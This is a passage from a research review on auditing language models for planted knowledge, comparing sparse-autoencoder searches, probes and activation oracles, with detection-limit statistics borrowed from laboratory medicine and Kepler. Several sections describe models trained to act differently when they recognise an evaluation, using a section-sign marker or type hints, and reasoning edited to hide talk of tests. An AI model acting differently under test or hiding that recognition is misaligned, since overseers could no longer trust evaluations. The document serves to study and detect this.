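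Questioning the model worked better than every readout, but only with the right wording. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings for the model's answer on a separate set of prompts. One that ended "My analysis shows your gender is:" led to a correct guess 44.6% of the time, while one that ended "The gender I've concluded for you is:" did so 88.0% of the time. An auditor who tried only the first could easily have decided that the model held no information about the user's gender.

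The auditor's accuracy also depends on how the SAE features are presented. On direct prompts, written descriptions raised accuracy to 87.0%, while lists of similar words raised it only to 60.7%. On the secret-word models, word lists worked better when the model was giving hints, with 84.7% accuracy compared with 62.4% for descriptions. Researchers who had calibrated their search on secret words would therefore have chosen the worse format for finding a fact about a person.

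The SAE result proved fragile when Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) tested the same two models in *Retrieval is Enough*. Their SAE search scored 72% overall but only 58% on direct prompts. It used a later layer, kept 20 feature descriptions instead of 200, and hid the model's response from the guesser. An activation oracle scored 91%.

The paper's own method scored 94%. An AI agent writes pairs of sentences that differ in the concept of interest, here gender, and uses the difference between the two sets' average activations as a direction. The agent then checks whether fine-tuning moved the model's activations at "I" and "my" towards the male or female end of that direction. The method is in effect a supervised probe built from examples the agent writes and labels, and it needs the original model for comparison.

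It also requires knowing beforehand that gender is the attribute to look for, as does the SAE search. Following Cywiński and colleagues, Balasubramanian and Feizi discarded every feature whose description didn't mention gender before making a guess. Without that filter, the SAE search's accuracy fell to chance. An auditor checking a mathematics-and-chemistry model for any knowledge of its users would have no such filter, so 87% is a poor estimate of how often an open-ended search would succeed.

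### A marker for recognising tests

A user's gender stays the same in every conversation with these models, but a model may recognise a test on one prompt and not on the next. A probe for test recognition therefore has to track whether it occurs on each prompt, and researchers need a label for every prompt to check the probe's output.

Donnelly and colleagues built their model, a version of Qwen3.5-27B, to supply those labels. They trained it on the 164,470 documents about Guild AI, the fictional maker of the X100 models, and it learned to mark its answers to tests with the section sign (§). But it also kept mentioning this rule, and the sign appeared in 56% of its written reasoning.

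To stop this, Donnelly and colleagues collected the model's answers to benchmark questions and to WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots. They kept the benchmark answers that contained the sign and the WildChat answers that didn't. Another language model cut all talk of tests and markers from the reasoning. They trained the model on 5,000 of these edited answers and on 31,644 preference pairs. In half of the pairs, the rejected answer also left out the sign on a benchmark question or added it to a WildChat conversation. Afterwards the sign appeared in about 0.5% of the model's reasoning, though it still appeared in the answers.

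The next table gives the share of answers with the sign for all 16 datasets. In the last three columns, the system prompt identifies the model as an X100. The "looks like a test" column shows how often the original Qwen's reasoning included a remark that the question resembled a test item.

| Dataset | Original Qwen: looks like a test | Sign: X100 only | Sign: X100, evaluation stated | Sign: X100, evaluation denied |
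|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 34.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 43.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 44.5% | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 4.0% | 2.8% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.5% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests | 1.5% | 2.6% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| StrongREJECT with a jailbreak | 0.5% | 8.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
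| SG-Bench, harmful requests | 0.0% | 1.5% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| SG-Bench with jailbreaks | 6.0% | 19.8% | 82.0% | 0.4% |
| SG-Bench, multiple choice | 3.5% | 18.9% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| SG-Bench, judging another answer | 0.0% | 1.1% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks with tools | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment, office scenarios | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| EvalAwareBench, requests with test cues | 10.0% | 11.7% | 70.8% | 0.3% |
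| Triggers, requests with placeholders | 8.0% | 4.8% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 7.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Even without the sentence about evaluation, the model adds the marker to 72.4% of the prompts that the original Qwen treated as test items and to 16.5% of the others. The original Qwen also treated some harmful requests as possible tests by the user, but the marker appears on only 10.6% of those prompts, against 23.7% elsewhere.

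The sign is therefore a reasonable label for "this looks like an exam question" but a bad one for "this person is testing me", which is closer to knowledge of minds because it attributes a purpose to someone.

### Fifty readouts, none reliable

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations at 11 positions between the user's message and the early part of the response, all before the sign appeared. They built every readout on the original Qwen, so no readout contained information about what the sign means.

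Four of the ten linear probes are directions between prompts that state the setting, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six come from sentences in which the original Qwen wrote about being tested. The 22 Jacobian lens readouts add up the probability the lens gives to groups of words. One version subtracts the total for words such as "customer" and "production" from the total for words such as "benchmark" and "graded". The activation oracle answers the question "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" Varying the depth and wording gives 18 readouts.

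All three methods worked best at the last token before the reasoning begins. These are the AUROC scores at that token for the best readout of each type, on the four datasets Donnelly and colleagues used for the comparison.

| Dataset | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian lens readout | Best activation oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
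| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The best of the ten probes had a median of 0.661. Donnelly and colleagues also scored 12 neutral directions, choosing their layers in the same way, and the 95th percentile of those scores was 0.692. A direction unrelated to the question could therefore score as high as the best probe by chance. The four directions based on prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

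The marker labels were also used to pick the best lens readout from 22 candidates and the best oracle readout from 18, whereas an auditor has to choose a readout beforehand. The word list that Gurnee and colleagues published with the Jacobian lens needed no such choice and had a median of 0.531. The oracle still reached 0.580 at its best setting with its special training switched off, so the training added little.

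The BBH scores are especially suspect. Each BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. One of the prompt-based directions scored 0.931 on BBH just before the reasoning and 0.427 at the first token of the reasoning. A probe for recognised tests shouldn't reverse like that within a few tokens.

WildChat is the main reason not to call the result a complete failure. Two methods reached about 0.8 there, on conversations with real users.

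Adding one of the directions that couldn't predict the sign to the model's activations still changed how often the sign appeared. Donnelly and colleagues took the direction from 16 pairs of prompts, which had a median AUROC of 0.485 as a probe, and added it while the model answered. When they pushed towards evaluation, the sign appeared on 40.8% of HarmBench prompts instead of 5.0%, and when they pushed the other way, it appeared on 0.2%. Perhaps pushing along this direction has much the same effect as stating in the prompt that this is a test, while the differences between unlabelled prompts show up elsewhere in the activations. If so, an auditor can't assume that a direction which changes behaviour will also detect the knowledge behind it.

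### Why the readouts may have failed

The simplest explanation is that the probes used the wrong direction. The three rounds of training between the original Qwen and the marker model may have rotated the relevant direction, as persona training did in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments. Donnelly and colleagues never fitted a probe directly to the marker labels, so their results have no upper limit for comparison, unlike Checkervarty's. The information may be easy to read with the right probe, or it may not be present before the model starts to answer.

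The test is still fair, because someone auditing a restricted model also has no labels to fit a probe to and would have to use a direction from another model.

It's also possible that the model has only learned to add the sign to text in exam format, without recognizing a test. BBH fits this explanation well, because the first word there nearly determines whether the sign appears. In that case, a probe for "I am being evaluated" would correctly find nothing.

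The last column of the marker table is the best evidence against the idea that the model adds the sign out of habit, based only on a question's format. The MMLU questions keep their format when the system prompt includes "You are not currently being evaluated", yet the sign disappears from almost all the answers. But a slightly more complicated habit of adding the sign to exam answers unless the prompt rules out a test would also explain this. Stating that the model is deployed for a customer hardly changes the MMLU rate, which stays at 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so the model isn't necessarily wrong to add the sign in that case.

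Chance may also limit how well a readout can predict the sign. Donnelly and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and found that the overall share with the sign was fairly stable, ranging from 8.5% to 14.0% on EvalAwareBench. They used this to justify taking one answer per prompt as the label. But the overall share could stay at 12% even if the sign appeared on different prompts each time. No readout of the activations before the reasoning could predict that variation, because those activations are the same for all eight samples. Donnelly and colleagues could settle this by reporting how often each prompt gets the sign.

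Donnelly and colleagues' comparison is also stricter than most on the subject because they compare prompts within one dataset, which removes many of the differences a probe could otherwise use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes separate real evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama 3.3 70B, with no planted knowledge. Such a probe can use any difference between the two collections of text, which was Noël's objection to published scores of this kind.

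### Type hints and fictional chatbots

Researchers have planted descriptions of AI systems in models since at least 2023. In *Taken Out of Context*, Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots and tested whether the models would behave as described. They were studying situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell whether it is being tested or deployed.

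Hua and colleagues later applied the idea to evaluation by training a version of the reasoning model Llama Nemotron 49B. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, by Kroiz, Kocher and Hua, describes this model, which writes Python type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a function takes) during evaluation but not in deployment. It also learned to treat anything from a fictional company called Wood Labs as an evaluation. Like the section sign, the type hints show what the model has inferred even if the model doesn't mention the inference in its reasoning.

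Kroiz and colleagues used the version of the model trained on documents alone. With written reasoning switched off, it still used type hints more often when the prompts suggested an evaluation, though they discarded 17% of these answers because the model reasoned anyway. They also steered its activations along a direction between "evaluation" and "deployed" prompts, taken from the model before any planting. This changed the rate of type hints in the expected way, which agrees with Donnelly and colleagues' steering result.

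They also looked for signs of recognition before the model put it into words, by tracking the probability of words such as "evaluation" through the reasoning in two examples. The probability spiked suddenly instead of rising gradually, so it gave no useful early warning. In this version, planting the company name had only partly worked, because a system prompt linked to Wood Labs often failed to make the model treat a conversation as an evaluation. Hua and colleagues needed further training to fix that. A short project at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also uses the extra type hints to measure awareness missing from the written reasoning.

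The most encouraging probe results come from models of this type. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled the models' reasoning until it no longer mentioned evaluation. Their Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation contexts, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model did so 65.3 points more often. They trained linear probes on non-coding contrasts between evaluation and deployment, then applied them to coding tasks. On the responses, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 in Nemotron and 0.71 in Qwen3.5.

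These figures don't necessarily contradict Donnelly and colleagues. Montoya and colleagues probably scored the probes on whether the context was an evaluation, which is easier than predicting what the model would do on one particular prompt. The probes scored higher on Nemotron than on Qwen3.5, even though Nemotron's behaviour differed far less between the two contexts, so a context can leave a strong internal trace without strongly affecting behaviour.

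*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the steering direction of an evaluation-aware model into context probes, for recognising the situation, and behaviour probes, for choosing an action. Steering along one of the context probes made the model act more as it would in a test, without a matching rise in talk about tests. The context probe matters more for a claim that a model lacks self-knowledge, because a model could recognise its situation without acting on it, and markers and type hints label only the cases where it acts.

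### What these models leave untested

None of these models learned a psychological concept from its planted training. Gemma already had concepts of women and men, and the 500 questions only linked one of the two to the word "I". The original Qwen's outputs already described BBH problems as looking like test items, and the documents added a symbol for something it could already recognise. In a restricted model, the concept would be new, and the readouts might have much less relevant information to use. For example, the SAE had gender features because it was trained on general text, which often mentions women and men.

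Gender also hardly varies, so a readout can find it without detecting what a person thinks. Success on the user-gender models is therefore weak evidence that a readout can detect false beliefs, intentions or embarrassment. Recognising an exam question isn't much closer to these mental states than gender is.

The stories about a technician and a flask of ethanol would test one such ability, keeping track of a false belief. Emotion would need a different design. In the planted stories, a chemist who once burned a hand avoids a gas burner, and in the sham stories, a chemist avoids it because the gas is off. When a colleague offers each of them a spirit lamp, the burned chemist hesitates, while the other lights it at once. A model can predict this difference if it has learned something about fear, but not if it has learned only that the chemist avoids the burner. Researchers could then check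 whether their probes distinguish the planted model from the sham-trained one.

Self-knowledge has a similar gap, because the marker and the type hints concern only whether the model is facing a test. Donnelly and colleagues also asked their model about its identity, and it replied that it belonged to Guild AI's X100 family, even without a system prompt, but they didn't test whether a probe could find that belief. The belief would be a useful target because an auditor who wants to show that a model knows nothing about itself would probably first check whether it represents itself as a model at all.

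## From hits and misses to a detection limit

Most of the tests so far produce a percentage, such as the share of secret words that a readout recovered. An auditor who has searched a restricted model and found nothing also needs to know the smallest amount of knowledge the search can reliably detect, and how likely the model is to have knowledge that the search missed. Laboratory medicine faced the same problem in testing for viruses, as did astronomy in searching for planets, and the calculation for planted knowledge borrows from both.

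### Diluted virus

After Brazil's Zika epidemic, two blood banks in the state of São Paulo screened 109,296 donors and found one who carried the virus. That is reassuring only if the test can detect small amounts of virus. Ferreira, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Zika virus surveillance post-epidemic in blood donors from São Paulo, Brazil 2016–2020*, measured the smallest amount it could detect by diluting the virus to known concentrations and testing each concentration 20 times.

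| Copies of viral RNA per millilitre | Positive tests out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 |

They then fitted a logistic curve to the counts,

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10}(c + 1)$$

where $P$ is the probability of a positive test at concentration $c$. Setting $P$ to 0.95 and solving for $c$ gives the detection limit, which they report as 7.56 copies per millilitre. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to the same counts puts it nearer 8.6, with a 95% interval from roughly 4.5 to 16. They tested nothing between 5 and 10 copies, so the answer depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

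The Zika test gives a yes or a no. Many laboratory tests return a number instead, and a blank sample, with none of the substance in it, rarely reads exactly zero. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, describe a calculation in two steps for these:

$$\text{limit of blank} = \text{mean}_{\text{blank}} + 1.645 \, \text{SD}_{\text{blank}}$$

$$\text{limit of detection} = \text{limit of blank} + 1.645 \, \text{SD}_{\text{low}}$$

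SD is the standard deviation of repeated readings, and "low" refers to samples with a small, known amount of the substance. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 95% of readings from blanks fall below the first limit, and 95% of readings from samples at the second limit fall above the first. An older practice used only blanks and set the detection limit at two or more standard deviations above their mean. Blanks alone give no evidence that a sample with a little of the substance would read any higher than a blank. Armbruster and Pry quote a criticism that such a limit "defines only the ability to measure nothing". The same criticism applies to an auditor who has tried a probe only on models without the knowledge.

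### Planets that the software missed

The Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars for four years to detect the slight, regular dimming caused by a planet passing in front of its star. One program flagged possible planets, and a second, the Robovetter, rejected those that looked like noise. To estimate how common planets are, astronomers had to know how many the software missed.

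Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, added artificial dips to the recordings of 146,295 stars and ran the search program as usual. It recovered 45,281 of the dips, or 31%. The figure is low because they made many of the dips too weak to detect, to see where detection begins to fail. For stars with well-behaved noise and orbits shorter than 350 days, the fitted curve levels off at 97.31%, so the program missed a few dips even when the signal was strong. Its sensitivity varied considerably between software versions, and Christiansen and colleagues insist that anyone using a Kepler catalogue use the sensitivity measured for the version that produced it.

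Artificial planets alone would have been a poor test, because a vetting program could detect every one of them by passing everything, as *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII* (2015) points out. The Kepler team therefore also needed recordings without planets, which it made by altering real ones. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. Turning a recording upside down makes each dip a brightening, which the software ignores. Shuffling the seasons of observation stops a real planet's dips from recurring at regular intervals. Between them, the altered recordings keep the main kinds of instrumental noise without the planet signals, so anything the software finds in them is a false alarm. When a study first corrected for false alarms as well as misses, the estimated number of small planets in long orbits fell by about half.

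For weak signals with orbital periods of 200 to 500 days, Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, found that the Robovetter kept 76.7% of the artificial planets, but only 50.5% of the candidates in the catalogue were genuine signals rather than noise. Of 100 such candidates, about 50 would be genuine, out of about 66 genuine signals that reached the Robovetter. These rates apply to the real search only because the same program vetted the real, artificial and altered signals. The team had the resources to inject only planets with orbital periods up to 500 days, so estimates for longer periods rely on extrapolation.

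### Setting the threshold

With planted knowledge, the blanks are negative controls: sham-trained copies and, where researchers can train several, unplanted models. Each goes through the whole search and gets a score, such as a probe's AUROC. Let $B$ be the number of negative controls, $T_b$ the score of control $b$, and $T$ the score of the model under test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the calculation

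$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

and the search reports knowledge if $\hat{p}$ is at most 0.05. With 20 controls, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a model has to outscore all 20. With 99 controls, it can rank behind four of them.

The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently significant brain activity using a standard analysis. The paper's experiments show why chance is a bad threshold. Probes on the language model BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative better than guessing at every layer. So did probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the results for the real model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the copies at any layer. A random network still preserves information about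 which words are in the text, and a probe can use that information. A probe for beliefs could do the same if the wording of the stories revealed the answers.

Sham-trained copies are a stricter comparison than random ones, but they inherit whatever social knowledge the restricted model already has. If it has a lot, every sham scores high, the threshold rises, and the restricted model appears to lack that knowledge. The auditor therefore needs a second threshold from something that certainly lacks the knowledge. This could be copies with random weights, or probes fitted to the restricted model's own activations with shuffled labels, much like Kepler's shuffled seasons. If the restricted model scores below the first threshold but above the second, the auditor still has to find out whether the excess comes from wording or from knowledge.

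The false-positive rate then has to be measured on fresh negative controls, because the old ones were used to set the threshold. Armbruster and Pry give 60 samples as a practical number for a manufacturer establishing a limit and 20 for a laboratory checking it. If 60 fresh controls produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. If they produce three, it could be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

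To keep the search blind, a colleague gives the planted copies, the fresh controls and the restricted model random code names. The searchers record a verdict on every model before anyone reveals which is which. Christiansen and colleagues call removing people from the vetting the most important step in measuring Kepler's detection rate. That is possible for a probe with a fixed threshold, but when a search depends on somebody's reading of a feature list, blinding is the nearest substitute.

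### Wide searches

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features. If an auditor tests 10,000 features that have nothing to do with people, each at the 5% level, about 500 will pass by chance. The auditor can correct for this by searching every negative control just as widely, with the same features, layers and prompts, recording only the best score in each, and setting the threshold from those best scores. The neutral directions that Donnelly and colleagues scored are a small-scale example.

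The more features a search covers, the higher the best one has to score to pass. If the scores of irrelevant features are independent and normally distributed, one feature chosen in advance has to score 1.6 standard deviations above the mean to pass at the 5% level, while the best of 10,000 has to score 4.4 above it. Faint knowledge that would have passed the first threshold will often fail the second. The control has to apply the higher threshold to the planted copies too, or it will overstate the sensitivity of the search.

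An auditor also can't rely on whether a feature's label makes sense. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from networks with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. The person reading the features should therefore also read lists from the negative controls, without knowing which lists are which.

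### Counting planted items

Suppose researchers plant 20 facts, test each with 50 statements, and find that the probe is right on 700 of the 1,000. This experiment has 20 trials, one for each planted fact, not 1,000. If the model has stored a fact in a form that the probe can't read, all 50 statements about it will tend to fail together. The researchers therefore need a rule, fixed beforehand, for when a fact counts as found.

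*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect of such grouping on ordinary benchmarks. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when every question was treated as independent and 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for the shared passages. Repeated answers to the same question cause the same problem, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for it in the same way. Some published samples are therefore effectively smaller than they look. AuditBench, for example, has 896 runs for each tool but only 14 different planted behaviours.

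The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval shows how precisely $k$ hits in $n$ trials determine the sensitivity $s$. Its lower end is the value of $s$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} s^i (1-s)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

The lower end of the interval is the sensitivity $s$ at which $k$ or more hits would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the sensitivity at which $k$ or fewer would. For 20 hits in 20 trials, the lower end satisfies $s^{20} = 0.025$, so $s = 0.83$.

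| Planted items found | Share found | Exact 95% interval for the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 42 of 60 | 70% | 57% to 81% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 60 of 60 | 100% | 94% to 100% |
| 72 of 72 | 100% | 95% to 100% |

A perfect score on 20 items is therefore compatible with a search that misses one item in six. The more familiar error bar, $\hat{s} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})/n}$, has zero width when the search finds every item. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using it for small samples. They prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one, which they consider needlessly wide. The choice makes little difference here, since the Wilson interval for 20 of 20 starts at 84%. The wider interval seems safer for a claim of absence.

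### From dose to detection limit

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers plant 120 different facts about people in 120 copies of a mathematics-and-chemistry model, one fact per copy, with 20 copies at each of six doses. They have already set the threshold using sham-trained copies.

| Documents per fact | Facts found out of 20 | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 15% |
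| 2,000 | 8 | 40% |
| 4,000 | 14 | 72% |
| 8,000 | 18 | 91% |
| 16,000 | 20 | 98% |

With $d$ for the number of documents, the best-fitting logistic curve is

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = -15.44 + 4.56 \log_{10} d$$

At $P = 0.95$ the left side is 2.94, which gives a detection limit $d$ of about 11,000 documents. The search finds half of the facts at about 2,500 documents. With 20 copies per dose, the 95% interval for the detection limit is roughly 6,300 to 19,000 documents, and a careful auditor would quote the upper end.

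The calculation of that interval relies on the 120 facts being different. If the researchers had planted the same 20 facts at all six doses, a fact that was hard to find at one dose would probably be hard to find at the next, and they would have had to account for that when calculating the interval.

A plain logistic curve also assumes that detection rises from 0% to 100%. Neither end is safe. The search will report something in a few copies even when the dose is zero, and Kepler's curve levelled off below 100%. A more careful version is

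$$P(d) = f + (c - f)\, \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} d)$$

where $f$ is the false-positive rate, $c$ is the ceiling and $\sigma$ is the logistic function used for the probes. If $c$ is 0.9, no dose reaches 95% and the search has no 95% detection limit, but the plain curve would still return one. Researchers can check for a ceiling by including a few doses far above the expected limit. They also need several doses in the range where detection is neither rare nor certain, because the others say little about how steep the curve is.

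Copies given the same dose can learn very different amounts, so it's worth fitting a second curve with the expression rate in place of the number of documents.

### The chance that the knowledge is there anyway

Now suppose the search finds nothing in the restricted model. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has the knowledge. Take 1,000 such models with $p = 0.5$, a sensitivity $s$ of 0.9 and a false-positive rate $f$ of 0.05. The search misses 50 of the 500 models that have the knowledge, and correctly finds nothing in 475 of the 500 that lack it. Of the 525 empty results, 50 come from models with the knowledge, or about 10%. In general, by Bayes' theorem,

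$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $s = 0.3$ instead of 0.9, the search lowers the auditor's probability only from 50% to 42%. The next table keeps $f$ at 0.05.

| Sensitivity | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 42% | 75% |
| 70% | 7% | 24% | 56% |
| 90% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 17% |

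The starting probability has to come from evidence other than the planted control, such as how thoroughly the developer filtered the training data. Two auditors who start with different probabilities will still disagree after the search. The false-positive rate hardly matters at this stage. With $p = 0.5$ and $s = 0.9$, raising $f$ from 5% to 20% changes the final probability only from 10% to 11%.

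Uncertainty about the sensitivity matters much more. If the search found 14 of 20 planted items, the interval for the sensitivity runs from 46% to 88%. Starting from 50%, the chance that the knowledge is there then falls to between 36% and 11%. If the search found all 20 and the auditor took the sensitivity to be 100%, the chance would be exactly 0%, which can't be right. Bowyer and colleagues also offer a Bayesian method that treats all sensitivities as equally likely beforehand. After $k$ hits in $n$ trials, the average sensitivity is then $(k+1)/(n+2)$. For 20 of 20 this is 95.5%, and the chance that the knowledge is there is about 5%.

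The formula treats knowledge as either present or absent, but sensitivity depends on the amount. In the invented example, suppose the auditor gives a 50% chance to no knowledge, 25% to an amount as easy to detect as 2,500 documents, and 25% to an amount as easy to detect as 11,000. After an empty search, the three chances become 78%, 20% and 2%. The search has nearly ruled out the larger amount but has done little about the smaller one. (Whether planted documents are a fair measure of knowledge that a model picked up by itself is a separate problem.)

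### Several probes

Most audits use more than one probe. The share of planted facts that two probes both miss equals the product of their miss rates only if the misses are independent, and they rarely will be, because the probes read the same activations, often at the same layers and on the same test stories. If each probe misses 30% of the facts, the share missed by both may therefore be higher than 9%. In Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed-biography model, a second probe on the names would have failed along with the first.

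Kepler's misses clustered as well. On stars with strongly correlated noise, which usually comes from changes in the star's own brightness, detection levelled off at 90% instead of 97%. A second search of the same recordings would probably have missed more signals from the same stars.

If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + \rho \sqrt{m_A(1-m_A)\,m_B(1-m_B)}$$

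If each probe misses 30% of facts, both miss the same 9% of facts when $\rho$ is 0, 19.5% when it is 0.5, and 30% when it is 1, in which case the second probe detects no facts that the first misses.

Researchers don't need to estimate $\rho$, because they can treat the whole set of probes as one search and count how many planted items it finds. Suppose two probes each miss 6 of 20 items, and 5 of the missed items are the same. Together they find 15 items, so the pair's sensitivity is 75%. Multiplying their miss rates, as if the misses were independent, would give a sensitivity of 91%. If the knowledge has a 50% chance of being present before the search, and the pair's false-positive rate is 5%, an empty result lowers that chance to 21%. With the 91% figure, it would appear to fall to 9%. The pair also needs its own threshold, because two probes that each raise a false alarm on 5% of clean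 models can together raise one on up to 10%.

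## How the method of planting changes the detection rate

A search's measured sensitivity or detection limit depends on how the knowledge was planted. If researchers plant the same knowledge by another method, the search may find it much more or much less often, even when the models' answers show it at the same rate. Some training methods leave traces that are unrealistically easy to find, which makes the search look more sensitive than it is. Others damage the model, which can make the knowledge harder to read and the search look less sensitive than it is.

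### Traces on unrelated text

A model that has just trained on 40,000 documents about cakes may carry a trace of cakes in its activations whatever it is processing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces by model diffing, which means comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it was made from. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their activations at the middle layer:

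$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i) \right)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation at position $j$ of text $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. They used only the first five positions. The texts are not specifically related to the planted material, so a difference that remains after averaging is a constant shift that fine-tuning added to the model's activations.

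They used the logit lens, a Patchscope and steering to turn the shift into words. The Patchscope puts the shift into a prompt of repeated words ("man → man", "hello → hello") in place of the last word's activation, so the model's next word indicates what the shift represents. For steering, they added the shift to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For this model, the Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

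The test covered 33 planted models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents about false facts, six on bad advice and six on the word-guessing game, and the last was the cat model. An AI agent built on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model was trained on. It could ask the fine-tuned model and its original a limited number of questions. The comparison agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead of the readings.

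| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Named the broad topic | Also got specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of the shift | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Readings of the shift | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspected that the shift was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes all the time, without waiting for evidence that the text is about them. To test this, they removed the shift. At every position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the same part of the original model's activation:

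$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}$$

Replacing activations along the direction of the shift worsened predictions on the planted documents in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, the replacement improved predictions in two of the three models. Predictions from the third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions worsened them about as much, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of the shift itself.

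If overfitting is the cause, other text in the training mix should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents and added up to 80,000 web pages. Even 4,000 pages weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000 the agent, on average, could no longer reliably identify more than the broad topic. But the extra text also weakened belief in the planted false facts. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 pages reduced the trace to the baseline, and belief fell much more than in the other two models. Training on fewer documents had the same trade-off. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA correction made the trace slightly stronger.

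Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with the versions that had no chat training, and found no clear trace of ordinary chat training apart from seven Chinese phrases at one position in one model. The trace was also nearly absent in three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images using more varied data, though the agent could still sometimes name the subject.

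A restricted model that picked up some knowledge of people from chemistry textbooks would have learned it from a small share of varied text. This is more like chat training than like training on 40,000 documents about one claim. A search that depends on a constant trace could therefore succeed on most planted copies but have little chance of finding the restricted model's knowledge.

Sham-trained copies won't always reveal this problem. In the stories about a flask of ethanol, only the planted version includes a technician, so a constant trace of "people" would appear in the planted copies but not in the shams. It would count as a hit even if the search had found nothing about beliefs.

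### Seven ways to plant the same quirk

AuditBench had already found that models planted through documents are easier to audit than those planted through demonstrations, but without matching how strongly they expressed the planted behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did match it. They planted three quirks in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. One is a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, another is a preference for Italian food, and the third is a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They planted each quirk in seven ways:

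- synthetic documents, alone or mixed with an equal amount of other text;
- demonstrations, alone or mixed;
- preference pairs, alone or mixed;
- preference pairs built into normal post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

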